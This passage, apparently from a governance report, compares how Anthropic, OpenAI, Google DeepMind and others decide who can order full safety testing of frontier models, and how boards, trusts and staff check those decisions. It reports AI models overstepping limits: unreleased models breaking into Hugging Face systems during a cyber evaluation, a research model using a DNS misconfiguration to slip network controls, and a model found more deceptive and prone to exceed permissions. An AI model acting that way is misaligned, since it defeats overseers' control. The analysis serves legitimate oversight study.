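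That is a reasonable way to detect a runaway process, but it could delay the warning. If a chip shortage were causing the slowdown, progress could jump as soon as the shortage ended, and the AI tools responsible would already have been in use for some time.

The definition also reduces what an order to test could achieve. Staff can test whether one model can replace researchers, but those tests cannot show whether the whole field has sped up. Showing that requires data from several generations of models and an estimate of what would have happened without AI. The consequences have since become more serious. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic activated part of its policy in November 2026.

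### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

Anthropic rewrote the policy mainly because of competition. Earlier versions committed it to keeping the risks from its own models acceptably low, whatever other developers did. By 2026 it thought that if it paused alone, less careful companies could take the lead. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

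Anthropic therefore separated what it will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still commits to delaying development in some circumstances, for example if it has or will soon have a model past the automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It also says it remains free to pause at other times.

This argument explains why a company might give up a promise to pause, but it does much less to explain why it would give up a rule about testing.

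Another of Anthropic's reasons fits the change in testing better. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the old threshold for AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required "more subjective" assessments than it would like. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it had already promised to write reports on the risk of sabotage for any later frontier model that was clearly more capable. In the new policy, Anthropic writes that it cannot specify far in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. If tests can no longer settle whether a model has passed one, a written argument that draws on many kinds of evidence is a sensible replacement, and requiring the tests is less valuable than it was.

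Uncertainty about which tests matter is a good reason to let someone order more of them, so it did not require removing the officer's discretion. Anthropic could have kept the one sentence granting that discretion alongside the Risk Reports with almost no added burden.

### A matter of trust

In an analysis published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund were cautiously favourable towards the change. They thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it would not follow. In their view, whether the change does more good than harm depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies respond.

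Mowshowitz agreed that Anthropic was right to be open about the change, but considered it a broken promise. In April, Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had relied on the earlier commitments, and that abandoning them would make it harder for companies and governments to trust one another. In a second post, which focused on the new text, Mowshowitz concluded that "the central principle is trust", because Anthropic can change the policy at any time and the policy relies on flexible standards such as a "strong argument". Mowshowitz described the policy as a plan of action and expected little in it to bind the company.

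Anthropic's later revisions give this criticism some support. It changed its automated-research threshold in April and again in July. In May it changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which now covers models that can substitute for scarce experts, of whom there might be only hundreds in the world. The earlier, broader wording covered models that could significantly help a threat actor. Mowshowitz worried that the new version neglects other routes to such a weapon. These changes don't show that Anthropic moved a threshold to avoid crossing it, and its reasons for the automated-research changes are detailed and plausible. But the chief executive and the RSO propose every change, and they also judge whether the Risk Reports are adequate. The board must approve the changes after consulting the trust.

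In the autumn, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin made the related complaint that Anthropic's separate framework for legal compliance contains no binding provisions on the company's internal use of its models, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded to Calvin's wider criticism with a list of decisions in which the company had given something up, including its delay of Mythos. The list is evidence of good intentions, but it does not answer the complaint about binding rules, because the Mythos delay was voluntary.

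### Who has the discretion now

Under version 2.2, only the RSO could require the full tests for the invented Model B from the previous section, while a fixed rule required them for Model C. Under version 3.4, no rule requires them for either model, and whether either needs a separate analysis is a matter of judgement. Anthropic therefore now has more discretion over testing, but the RSO's share of that discretion is smaller and less certain.

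Outsiders and employees have a harder time seeing when Anthropic uses that discretion. Under version 2.2, an employee who knew that a model had made a fourfold gain could show that the company had broken its rule by skipping the tests. Proving that a model was "significantly" more capable, and that Anthropic should have said so, is much harder. Anthropic does not have to publish, or even record, a determination that a model falls short of that standard.

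Outsiders do learn more afterwards. Mowshowitz wrote in August that his initial scepticism of the Risk Reports had been a mistake, because Anthropic was revealing a lot that it did not have to. The August report disclosed Model 2's existence and raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low. According to The Next Web, it also revealed that the filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months. Version 2.2 did not require Anthropic to publish regular reports of this kind.

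Outside experts can check some of this reasoning, but on Anthropic's terms. According to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's assessment of the misalignment chapter relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the assessment. Such a reviewer can point out that a test is missing from the report but cannot make Anthropic run it.

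## Who can order full testing at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers?

At OpenAI, a committee can ask for deeper tests, but the chief executive decides whether to delay a launch for them. Most other large developers have published rules about when they test their models, but not about who can demand more tests. They differ in which models they test automatically, who can ask for further tests, who judges the results, and who can overrule that judgement.

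### Which models OpenAI tests automatically

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. In version 2, dated 15 April 2025 and still the latest published, OpenAI set two thresholds for each danger, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk, for example by helping novices make a known biological weapon. It reaches Critical if it creates an unprecedented threat, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and while it is still developing a Critical one.

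OpenAI applies the framework to a new or changed system if it could plausibly reach a threshold and existing safeguards do not cover the resulting risks. This includes every frontier model OpenAI plans to release. It also includes agents (systems that carry out long tasks with tools) that substantially advance the frontier, even if only staff will use them. The framework applies again to an older model if OpenAI changes how people can use it, for instance by letting customers fine-tune it or by publishing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

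OpenAI's rule is broader than Anthropic's old rule in at least one way. OpenAI would have tested the hypothetical Model B, which met neither of Anthropic's fixed conditions, because it was a frontier model meant for release. It would also have tested an existing model that received much better tools three months after its last assessment, if someone classed the tools as a significant new feature.

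It is harder to tell which small updates are covered. OpenAI includes them, along with distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones), if their capabilities have risen unexpectedly far, but someone usually has to test a model to find that out. By default, OpenAI expects no extra safety measures for a model that it fine-tuned or distilled from one below High, unless there is reason to believe that the new model's abilities have grown significantly. That default looks optimistic, since fine-tuning can bring large gains cheaply.

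If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) makes the final decision. This is the SAG's clearest power over testing, because deciding that the framework applies triggers the automatic tests. However, OpenAI does not say who must bring unclear cases to the SAG, so a product team that thinks its update is obviously minor may never consult it.

### Can the committee require deeper tests?

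OpenAI runs automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations, on every covered model. Each test has a score, set in advance, that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. The biology tests, for example, cover five stages of making a weapon, from the initial idea to its release, including fixing laboratory problems. This automatic testing includes serious efforts to draw out the model's abilities, but no trials with people.

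OpenAI's second stage of testing, the deep dive, may involve expert testers, laboratory studies, outside evaluators or anything else the committee requests. The deep dive and the automated tests together are OpenAI's closest equivalent to a comprehensive assessment.

The committee decides whether to seek a deep dive after reading a Capabilities Report on the automated results. It can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or "recommend deep dive research" if it needs more evidence. Later, discussing models that may be near Critical, OpenAI writes that the committee "retains discretion over when to request" deep dives. "Request" is a little stronger than "recommend", but it isn't an order, and OpenAI does not say that staff must carry it out.

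In practice the committee probably has more influence than this suggests. A team that wants to launch a model needs a finding about its capabilities, and the committee can decline to give one until it has seen more tests. But the committee cannot force a test, because OpenAI's leadership can make decisions without it. In OpenAI's words, the committee "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".

Low automated scores do not prevent a deep dive. OpenAI says the committee may then conclude that the model is below the threshold and recommend no further action, but a committee that distrusted the scores could still ask for more testing. This power is OpenAI's closest equivalent to Anthropic's old discretionary trigger, and it is more flexible because the committee can ask for a single laboratory study instead of the full set of tests.

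OpenAI must still weigh the request against the launch schedule. When the committee considers safeguards, it tries to keep any further actions "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", and it may well do the same when it requests tests. OpenAI also promises periodic deep dives to check that the automated tests still work, but doesn't say how often. A fixed interval would help because automated tests go out of date, as two of the biology tests used on Astra apparently had.

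### The chief executive and the board

The committee's members are internal safety leaders from different parts of the company. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a delegate, appoints them for one-year terms and can reappoint them. It also appoints the chair, who makes any final decision the committee needs, including when members disagree about a deep dive.

Leadership makes the final decision on every deployment and accepts any remaining risk. It also provides the resources to carry out the framework. A laboratory study requires money and specialists, so leadership could obstruct a request for one by withholding them, without formally rejecting it.

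The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the chief executive. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that this would become an independent oversight committee chaired by Zico Kolter. The committee can review leadership's decisions and demand reports. The board can reverse a decision or "mandate a revised course of action", which is broad enough to include more testing. Under the framework as written, then, only the board can compel a test against the chief executive's wishes.

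To use that power, the directors have to know there was a disagreement. OpenAI gives the board committee "visibility into processes", but does not require anyone to forward a recommendation that leadership has rejected. The directors could sensibly ask to see all rejected recommendations.

OpenAI promises to document the advisory group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for very sensitive material. Anthropic's old clause didn't require such a record.

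### A second framework for legal compliance

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. The Preparedness Framework remains in force and defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Frontier Governance Framework starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, so it can cover dangers too small for the Preparedness Framework.

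Under the legal framework, OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the report on each of its most capable models. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the European code. This review checks whether the report is still accurate, and OpenAI can complete it without running any new tests.

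OpenAI has a firmer rule for models covered by the EU's AI Act. If it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting a model's risks, it will complete a new risk assessment and update the report as appropriate. Examples include a serious incident and further training that changes what the model can do. OpenAI does not say who decides whether the grounds are reasonable.

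Between full assessments, OpenAI "may from time to time" run lighter tests, for instance when it releases an updated model. These tests resemble Anthropic's old preliminary assessment but are optional.

Under the framework, the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides the models in the EU, also oversees their risks for European purposes. OpenAI does not expressly give those directors the power to order a test, and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for more detail on how it makes deployment decisions.

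Even a full round of testing at OpenAI leaves out harmful manipulation, such as influence operations and election interference, which is one of the dangers in the legal framework. OpenAI lists this danger but thinks monitoring after release may deal with it better than testing beforehand, and its approach to measuring manipulation is still at an early stage. Anyone asking for full testing at OpenAI would therefore have to ask for manipulation tests specifically.

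### How testing became dangerous in 2026

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework focuses on the decision to release a model. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had to deal with models that were dangerous before release, including while staff were testing them.

In July, unreleased OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking. It paused internal work on Astra until stricter security was ready, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

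Later that month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models the company meant to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. OpenAI also said it would change the Preparedness Framework to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* described this as a rewrite of a document that largely dates to 2023.

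In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the text before any of its models became Critical. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had become the first OpenAI model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI made that designation under the existing text, which it had not yet updated. It had separately announced stronger safeguards for Astra.

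These events complicate any power to order tests, because testers find out what a model can do by removing its refusals and giving it good tools, which is also how someone would prepare it for an attack. An order to test is therefore useful only if the company has somewhere safe to run the tests. As of August, OpenAI had moved some of Astra's training and evaluations into environments that met its new security standard, but many other workloads were still waiting to be moved. It gave priority to safety and alignment work.

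Safe testing also takes more computing power. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. By that estimate, an evaluation that needs 1,000 hours of computing would need roughly another 200 for monitoring, though the figure varies a lot between workloads.

The monitoring process gives some employees the power to stop tests. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages staff from the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a sensible default, since briefly interrupting an evaluation does far less harm than another break-in would.

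In another escape, on 20 September, a research model used a flaw in the configuration of DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, to get around OpenAI's network controls and gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Even a committee with the strongest power to demand tests would have to wait for such a halt to end.

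### Safety cases and the power to veto

Eight days after that escape, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument about the risks of going ahead. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI called the full standard an aspiration because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

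OpenAI's training safety guidelines contain the strongest individual powers that the company has described. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a second staff member looks for weaknesses in the safety case and writes a dissent with an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the training run.

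A veto can work as an order to test, because a reviewer can withhold approval until staff have run a particular evaluation. Giving each reviewer a veto is also more protective than a majority vote. If three reviewers each had an independent 30% chance of spotting a serious flaw (an invented figure), at least one would spot it about 66% of the time, but a majority would spot it only about 22% of the time. The real advantage is probably smaller, because colleagues who read the same document tend to miss the same problems.

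It is unclear whether the chief executive could override a veto. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework reserves all final decisions for leadership, but OpenAI wrote it before these vetoes existed. The guidelines give the board's safety committee access to the safety cases and give auditors enough access to check them. Reportedly, the senior leader in charge of a training run is directly responsible for its safety case, and OpenAI includes this responsibility in performance reviews.

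The guidelines apply to reinforcement learning and not to internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* noted. Under these guidelines, a reviewer could use the veto to stop a model's training but not its release. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

### A review before staff can use a model

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into three stages: research in closed environments, use by employees for practical work, and release outside the company. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

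The review before staff use fills a gap in version 2, which covered an internal system only if it was an agent that substantially advanced the frontier or if forecasts suggested a severe risk during development. Staff use deserves this attention because, as IT之家 reported, a model may then gain access to the wider internet and to the company's code, Slack messages and internal infrastructure.

OpenAI is less clear about who carries out the review. It says its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's safety committee. Version 2, however, makes the advisory group responsible for reviewing every deployment within its scope. That duty presumably still applies to major releases, but the group's role in the earlier step seems optional.

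The reviewers also consider the model and its safeguards together. If they are unsure what a model can do, they can restrict its access instead of ordering more tests. That is often reasonable, and quicker, but it leaves the model's abilities uncertain until someone wants to lift the restriction.

OpenAI held back the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to exceed its permissions, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Those findings were about the model's behavior, whereas the three categories in the Preparedness Framework cover capabilities.

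### Google DeepMind

An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three developers' policies and found that all of them addressed when to test, typically during training, before deployment and afterwards. On accountability, the companies mostly said they intended to explore oversight by boards or outsiders. Other developers' frameworks are also more specific about timing than about accountability. The editions discussed below date from 2025, before California's frontier AI law took effect in January 2026, and the companies may have revised them since.

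Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) relied on early-warning evaluations. Each had an alert threshold below the dangerous level, so that staff would notice a model approaching the dangerous level before the next round of tests. For example, if a score of 60% indicated a dangerous ability and models usually gained 15 points between rounds, the alert would have to be at 45% or lower. If progress sped up to 25 points a round, an alert at 45% would come too late.

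Google DeepMind planned to assess each new frontier model before its first external release, and to reassess later versions that had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. These conditions for reassessment leave much to judgement, as does Anthropic's current phrase "significantly more capable". Google DeepMind did not name an officer who could insist on an assessment in a doubtful case.

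Committees had a clearer role once a model had reached a dangerous level of capability, because the company's governance bodies then had to find the model's safety case adequate before release. Version 3.0 of the framework extended such reviews to some large internal deployments. An earlier version had given the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council as an example of one such body. However, the framework did not expressly give these bodies the power to order a full assessment of a model that had set off no alert.

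### Microsoft

Microsoft's February 2025 Frontier Governance Framework came closest to the two-step process in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. Staff first ran a leading-indicator assessment during pretraining, after pretraining and before deployment, using general benchmarks for skills such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering. A model with frontier-level results then went through a deeper assessment of its dangerous capabilities, which rated the risk from low to critical.

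The first step led to the second by rule, so nobody had to be brave enough to ask for the deeper tests. But as with Effective Compute, general benchmarks can miss a narrow danger, and Microsoft named nobody who could order deeper tests of a model whose danger the benchmarks had missed. Executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, made the final deployment decision.

### Meta, Amazon, xAI and a Chinese framework

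Amazon's framework, also from February 2025, automatically required the company to test its frontier models for critical capabilities before deployment, and again before any major update that could meaningfully improve them. It assigned duties to specific roles at the company only after a model exceeded a threshold. The testers then had to report the result to the senior vice-president in charge of the team that developed the model, the chief security officer and legal counsel, and senior leaders had to approve the safeguards.

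In its February 2025 framework, Meta started from the catastrophic outcomes it wanted to prevent and asked whether a model would help someone bring them about. It would not release a model it rated high-risk, and would stop developing one it rated critical. Senior decision-makers had final authority, and the framework gave no one else a separate right to call for more tests.

xAI's framework of August 2025 relied more on numerical targets for a model's behaviour. For example, the model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about dangerous subjects. A target like this tests whether the safeguards work. It cannot show how much the model would help someone who got past them, which is what a comprehensive assessment is for. xAI planned to make particular staff responsible for particular risks, but did not say that they could order such an assessment.

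In China, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published comparable rules in July 2025. They proposed yellow lines as early warnings and red lines that a model should not cross. The document is a template for developers in general, so it does not designate an officer at any one company.

### The four answers compared

| Company and date of text | Tested automatically | Who can demand more | Who judges the results | Who can overrule |
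|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025, with changes in 2026) | Every frontier model planned for release, and some internal agents and updates | Safety Advisory Group can recommend or request; senior reviewers can veto training runs | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or delegate, then the board |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | New frontier models, and later versions with meaningful gains | Nobody named | Staff, then governance bodies | Not specified |
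| Microsoft (February 2025) | Advanced models get a quick test; strong results lead to deeper tests | Nobody named | Executive officers or delegates | Not specified |
| Amazon (February 2025) | Frontier models, and major updates that could add capabilities | Nobody named | Testers, then senior leaders | Not specified |
| Meta (February 2025) | Frontier models | Nobody named | Senior decision-makers | Not specified |
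| xAI (August 2025) | Models checked against behavioural targets | Nobody named | Not clearly assigned | Not specified |
| Anthropic (July 2026) | No fixed set of tests; regular Risk Reports | No express power | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve in some cases |

None of these texts expressly gives one named person the power to order a full assessment, as Anthropic's did until February 2026. OpenAI gives a committee the right to request one, and its vetoes over training may let a single senior leader insist on particular tests. Google DeepMind assigns committees to judge evidence but, like Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI, gives no one the power to demand more. At those companies, an employee who distrusts a reassuring result has to persuade someone with authority over the launch, who may also have the most to lose from a delay.

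## What limits the officer's discretion?

Anthropic's chief executive, board, Long-Term Benefit Trust and staff, along with an outside reviewer of procedure, can check the decisions of its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). Most of them get involved only when there is a document to review, such as a risk assessment or a complaint. A decision not to run a test usually produces no document, so these checks are better at catching weak reports than missing tests.

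### The chief executive and the board

The officer cannot approve a Risk Report alone, so a chief executive who finds the evidence insufficient can withhold approval until staff run more tests. But under version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, a model that met neither fixed condition had no Capability Report, so the chief executive had nothing to approve. The chief executive is also probably a better check on an officer who is too cautious than on one who is not cautious enough, because both answer for the company's success and launching on time helps the company.

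The board and the trust usually receive a Risk Report only after it is approved, when customers may already have been using the model for months. The board can tell the chief executive to run a test or delay a launch even if the policy doesn't say so, but directors aren't told which tests were not run.

The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic's board now has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The committee could ask for a regular list of models that had missed the full tests, but Version 3.4, from July, does not mention the committee or require anyone to send it such a list.

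The chief executive and the RSO can't drop an inconvenient rule on their own because the board must approve policy changes, but the board has been willing to drop rules too. It approved version 3.0, which removed the officer's power to order tests. One director defended that version's flexibility as better than the company binding itself in advance, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Version 2.2, which narrowed the security standard for ASL-3, took effect eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under that standard.

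Outsiders can't always follow such changes easily. In 2023 Anthropic promised that before it reached ASL-3, it would define ASL-4, including the warning signs that a model was approaching that level. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that Anthropic had not defined those warning signs when it released Opus 4, and that the company's main version history did not flag the dropped promise. Anthropic had explained the change in the policy's changelog and in a marked-up PDF, but disclosure that readers have to look for is a fairly weak form of public scrutiny.

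### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The trust's five members have no financial interest in Anthropic, unlike the officer, the chief executive and most of the staff. When Anthropic set up the trust in 2023, it wanted members with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The trust owns a special class of stock, Class T, that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. In 2023 it chose only one of the five directors, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*.

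Neil "Buddy" Shah, who comes from global health, chairs the trust. Richard Fontaine is a national security expert, and Anthropic chose Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar for his background in law, governance and international affairs. Ben Bernanke, former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined in July 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. His appointment appears to fill the fifth seat.

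None of the five is known mainly for work on AI safety. In 2023 the trustees included Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and has spent years on the technical problem of AI safety. Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's share prospectus, that the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

The trust has an unusual chance to spot a missing test because Anthropic promises to brief it regularly on model training and capability evaluations. Trustees can therefore hear about a model before anyone has finished a Risk Report. But company staff presumably prepare the briefings, and a trustee would need some technical knowledge to ask why a surprising virology score had not led to a trial with human participants.

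A trustee who did ask and disliked the answer would have few quick remedies. The trust can request an external review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewer. It can also refuse to approve a report that relies heavily on comparisons with competitors. It cannot order a test, and it cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explained. An Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap in 2023 that the trust could not remove any employee, which would include the RSO. To overrule the officer about one model, trustees would have to persuade or replace the directors, and the model would probably be on sale before they finished.

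### What the stock-market listing changed

The trust kept its majority of board seats when Anthropic went public in November 2026, but the seven co-founders gained control of 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. They hold those votes through Founder LLC, an entity they run, which has the single Class F share. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reported that each founder has one vote on how to use the share, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reported that a majority of the founders decides. Four founders can therefore decide the election of every director the trust does not choose. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus as also allowing the founders to overrule the trust if employees vote with them.

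The trust's power over the board also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempts it from having an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on its nominating committee.

The reported terms of the listing may help an officer who wants to order tests, though they gave no one a new power to do so. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the public interest against investors' returns, and the company warns in its prospectus that it may delay or abandon opportunities as a result. Outside shareholders who objected to a month of testing would have little ground for complaint and too few votes to stop it.

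### What employees can see and report

Employees are better placed than directors to notice a missing test, because some of them run the tests. Staff feedback on a Risk Report goes to the board and the trust, so a biologist who thought a model should have had an uplift trial could tell the directors without accusing anyone of wrongdoing.

Sharing the unredacted report with at least 200 employees helps catch false or incomplete claims, since someone who worked on an evaluation can compare the published result with the real one. It is less useful for catching omissions. Readers can see that a report has no uplift trial, but they may not see why the model needed one unless they know its other scores.

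Staff who think the company has broken the policy can report it, anonymously if they wish. Version 3.4 gives them a choice of recipients, including the RSO and at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic must investigate promptly, document its findings and correct any breach it confirms. It must also tell the board promptly if the breach involves a material safety risk.

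However, the director who receives a complaint about the officer does not have to be independent. Daniela Amodei, who chairs the board, co-founded the company with both people known to have held the officer's post. An employee might reasonably prefer to complain to an outside director, such as Narasimhan, Liddell or Reed Hastings, the lead independent director. Anthropic could fix this by adding the word "independent" to one sentence.

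The process has improved in other respects. Under version 2.2, the officer received the anonymous reports and updated the board on "substantial cases" and overall trends, so a complaint that the officer considered baseless might never have reached a director. The board now gets quarterly updates on reports of possible breaches, whether or not the company confirms them. Anthropic also added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

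Anthropic promises to protect people who report breaches from retaliation, in addition to any protection they have in law. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. It's less clear that the promise against retaliation covers an employee who thinks the officer followed the rules but made a bad decision. Version 2.2 promised separate channels for broader concerns, but version 3.4 has no equivalent.

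### The annual review of procedure

Anthropic is supposed to commission an outside review about once a year of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. Version 2.2 contained the same commitment in May 2025, so at least one review should have been due by now. As of late May 2026, the company's policy updates page listed no completed review. Anthropic did not commit to publishing these reviews, so it may have received one that the public cannot see.

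The nearest published substitute is Anthropic's own review of its first year under the policy. Besides the late evaluations and missing elicitation techniques, staff found that they had replaced the policy's placeholder tests for autonomy with new ones, although its wording may have required them to amend the policy first. They also found that the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold safety margin then required. Anthropic judged that all these lapses posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed a better process to track compliance.

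Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the list, but every item concerns tests that staff had run. A review like this checks whether each required step happened. An outside reviewer would probably do the same and not assess a poor decision to leave an optional power unused, because Anthropic limits the annual review to procedural compliance and excludes "substantive outcomes".

### A test that nobody ordered

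Suppose that version 2.2 is still in force and that Anthropic has just finished a new model, Model D. All the figures here are invented. The last full assessment was five months ago, and Model D has 3.7 times the Effective Compute of the model assessed then, just under the fourfold condition. Most of its scores have risen modestly, but its score on a test of fixing failed virology experiments has jumped from 45% to 70%.

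An evaluator tells the officer that a model's score has improved. The improvement is real, but the officer suspects that the test questions leaked into the training data, which does happen and would make the score meaningless, and decides not to order a full assessment.

The table follows this decision through each check, first under version 2.2 and then as if D had appeared under version 3.4.

| Check | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
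|---|---|---|
| Chief executive's joint decision | No Capability Report to judge | Judges D's risks in the next Risk Report |
| Notice to the board and the trust | None required | Both receive the Risk Report after approval; a trust briefing might mention D earlier |
| Internal feedback | No report to comment on | Staff can say that the virology evidence is thin |
| Circulation to staff | Nothing to circulate | At least 200 people see the full report |
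| Noncompliance reporting | No breach | Probably no breach, but the board would hear of a complaint in a quarterly update |
| Protection from retaliation | Covers reports of breaches | Covers reports of breaches |
| Annual outside review | Confirms that D was below the fixed conditions | Confirms that the Risk Report came out on time |
| Approval of policy changes | Not involved | Not involved |

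Under version 2.2, the evaluator and the officer might have been the only people who knew about both the jump and the decision. The evaluator could not call the decision a breach, because the policy stated that "no further testing is necessary" for a model that did not meet the conditions. The officer could cite the same sentence to anyone who asked.

The fixed conditions would at least have limited how long the problem went undetected. A month after the officer's decision, six months of improvements would have accumulated and the full tests would have become compulsory. If the tests took another month, Anthropic would have discovered the problem about two months after the decision. If D had been finished one month after the previous full assessment instead of five, the delay could have been about six months.

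Under version 3.4, many more people could eventually object, because D would appear in a Risk Report if D were still available. This is an improvement, but the report could come out as much as seven months after D's release. It might also describe the virology score as unreliable, based on the officer's explanation. The 200 readers would then see a reasonable sentence about leaked questions, and probably only someone who knew the test well would challenge it. If someone did, no fixed rule would require anyone to find out who was right.

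The evaluator's best option under the current policy might be to file a noncompliance report, even though it is likely to fail. Anthropic would have to investigate the report and mention it to the board, so the directors would learn of a disagreement they might otherwise have missed. It would be better if a worried employee did not have to allege a breach to inform the board. Anthropic could instead require the officer to write a short note on each model that does not undergo the full tests, listing any unusual scores and explaining why they did not justify more work. The chief executive, the board and the outside reviewer could then examine the note.

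### Who has held the post

Sam McCandlish was the RSO until October 2024, when Jared Kaplan took over, according to AI Productivity. Both are co-founders and senior executives. McCandlish was chief technology officer at the time and is now chief architect. Kaplan is chief science officer.

The current holder of the post is harder to identify because the policy does not name the officer. Kaplan probably still held it in February 2026, when Mowshowitz listed "the CSO" among those with a veto over major advances under version 3.0. A second Financial Express article, published around the November listing, gave Kaplan's title as chief science officer and did not mention the RSO post. Anthropic could easily publish the officer's name with each version of the policy.

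Kaplan was due to keep about 239 million Anthropic shares, including options and restricted stock, after selling about 3.4 million in the initial public offering. At the $83 offer price the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), that holding is worth nearly $20 billion before the cost of exercising the options. A 1% fall in the share price would reduce its value by almost $200 million. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic's leaders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity. If that includes Kaplan, the remaining fifth would still be worth about $4 billion.

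This doesn't mean that Kaplan or McCandlish ever skipped a test for money. Someone who owns that much of a company also loses heavily if one of its models causes a disaster. But Anthropic applies a much stricter standard to outside reviewers of its Risk Reports. Neither the reviewers nor their superiors may have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with anyone who works there. The company evidently accepts that such ties can distort a person's judgement of its risks, yet the officer who judges those risks first has had more such ties than almost anyone.

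The officer's job also overlaps with the work it oversees. A chief science officer wants the research to succeed and is likely to have helped choose the methods that produced a surprising score. In February 2026, Kaplan was one of the executives who publicly defended dropping the pledge to pause. That decision may well have been right, but an independent overseer would normally examine the argument for it instead of presenting it to the press.

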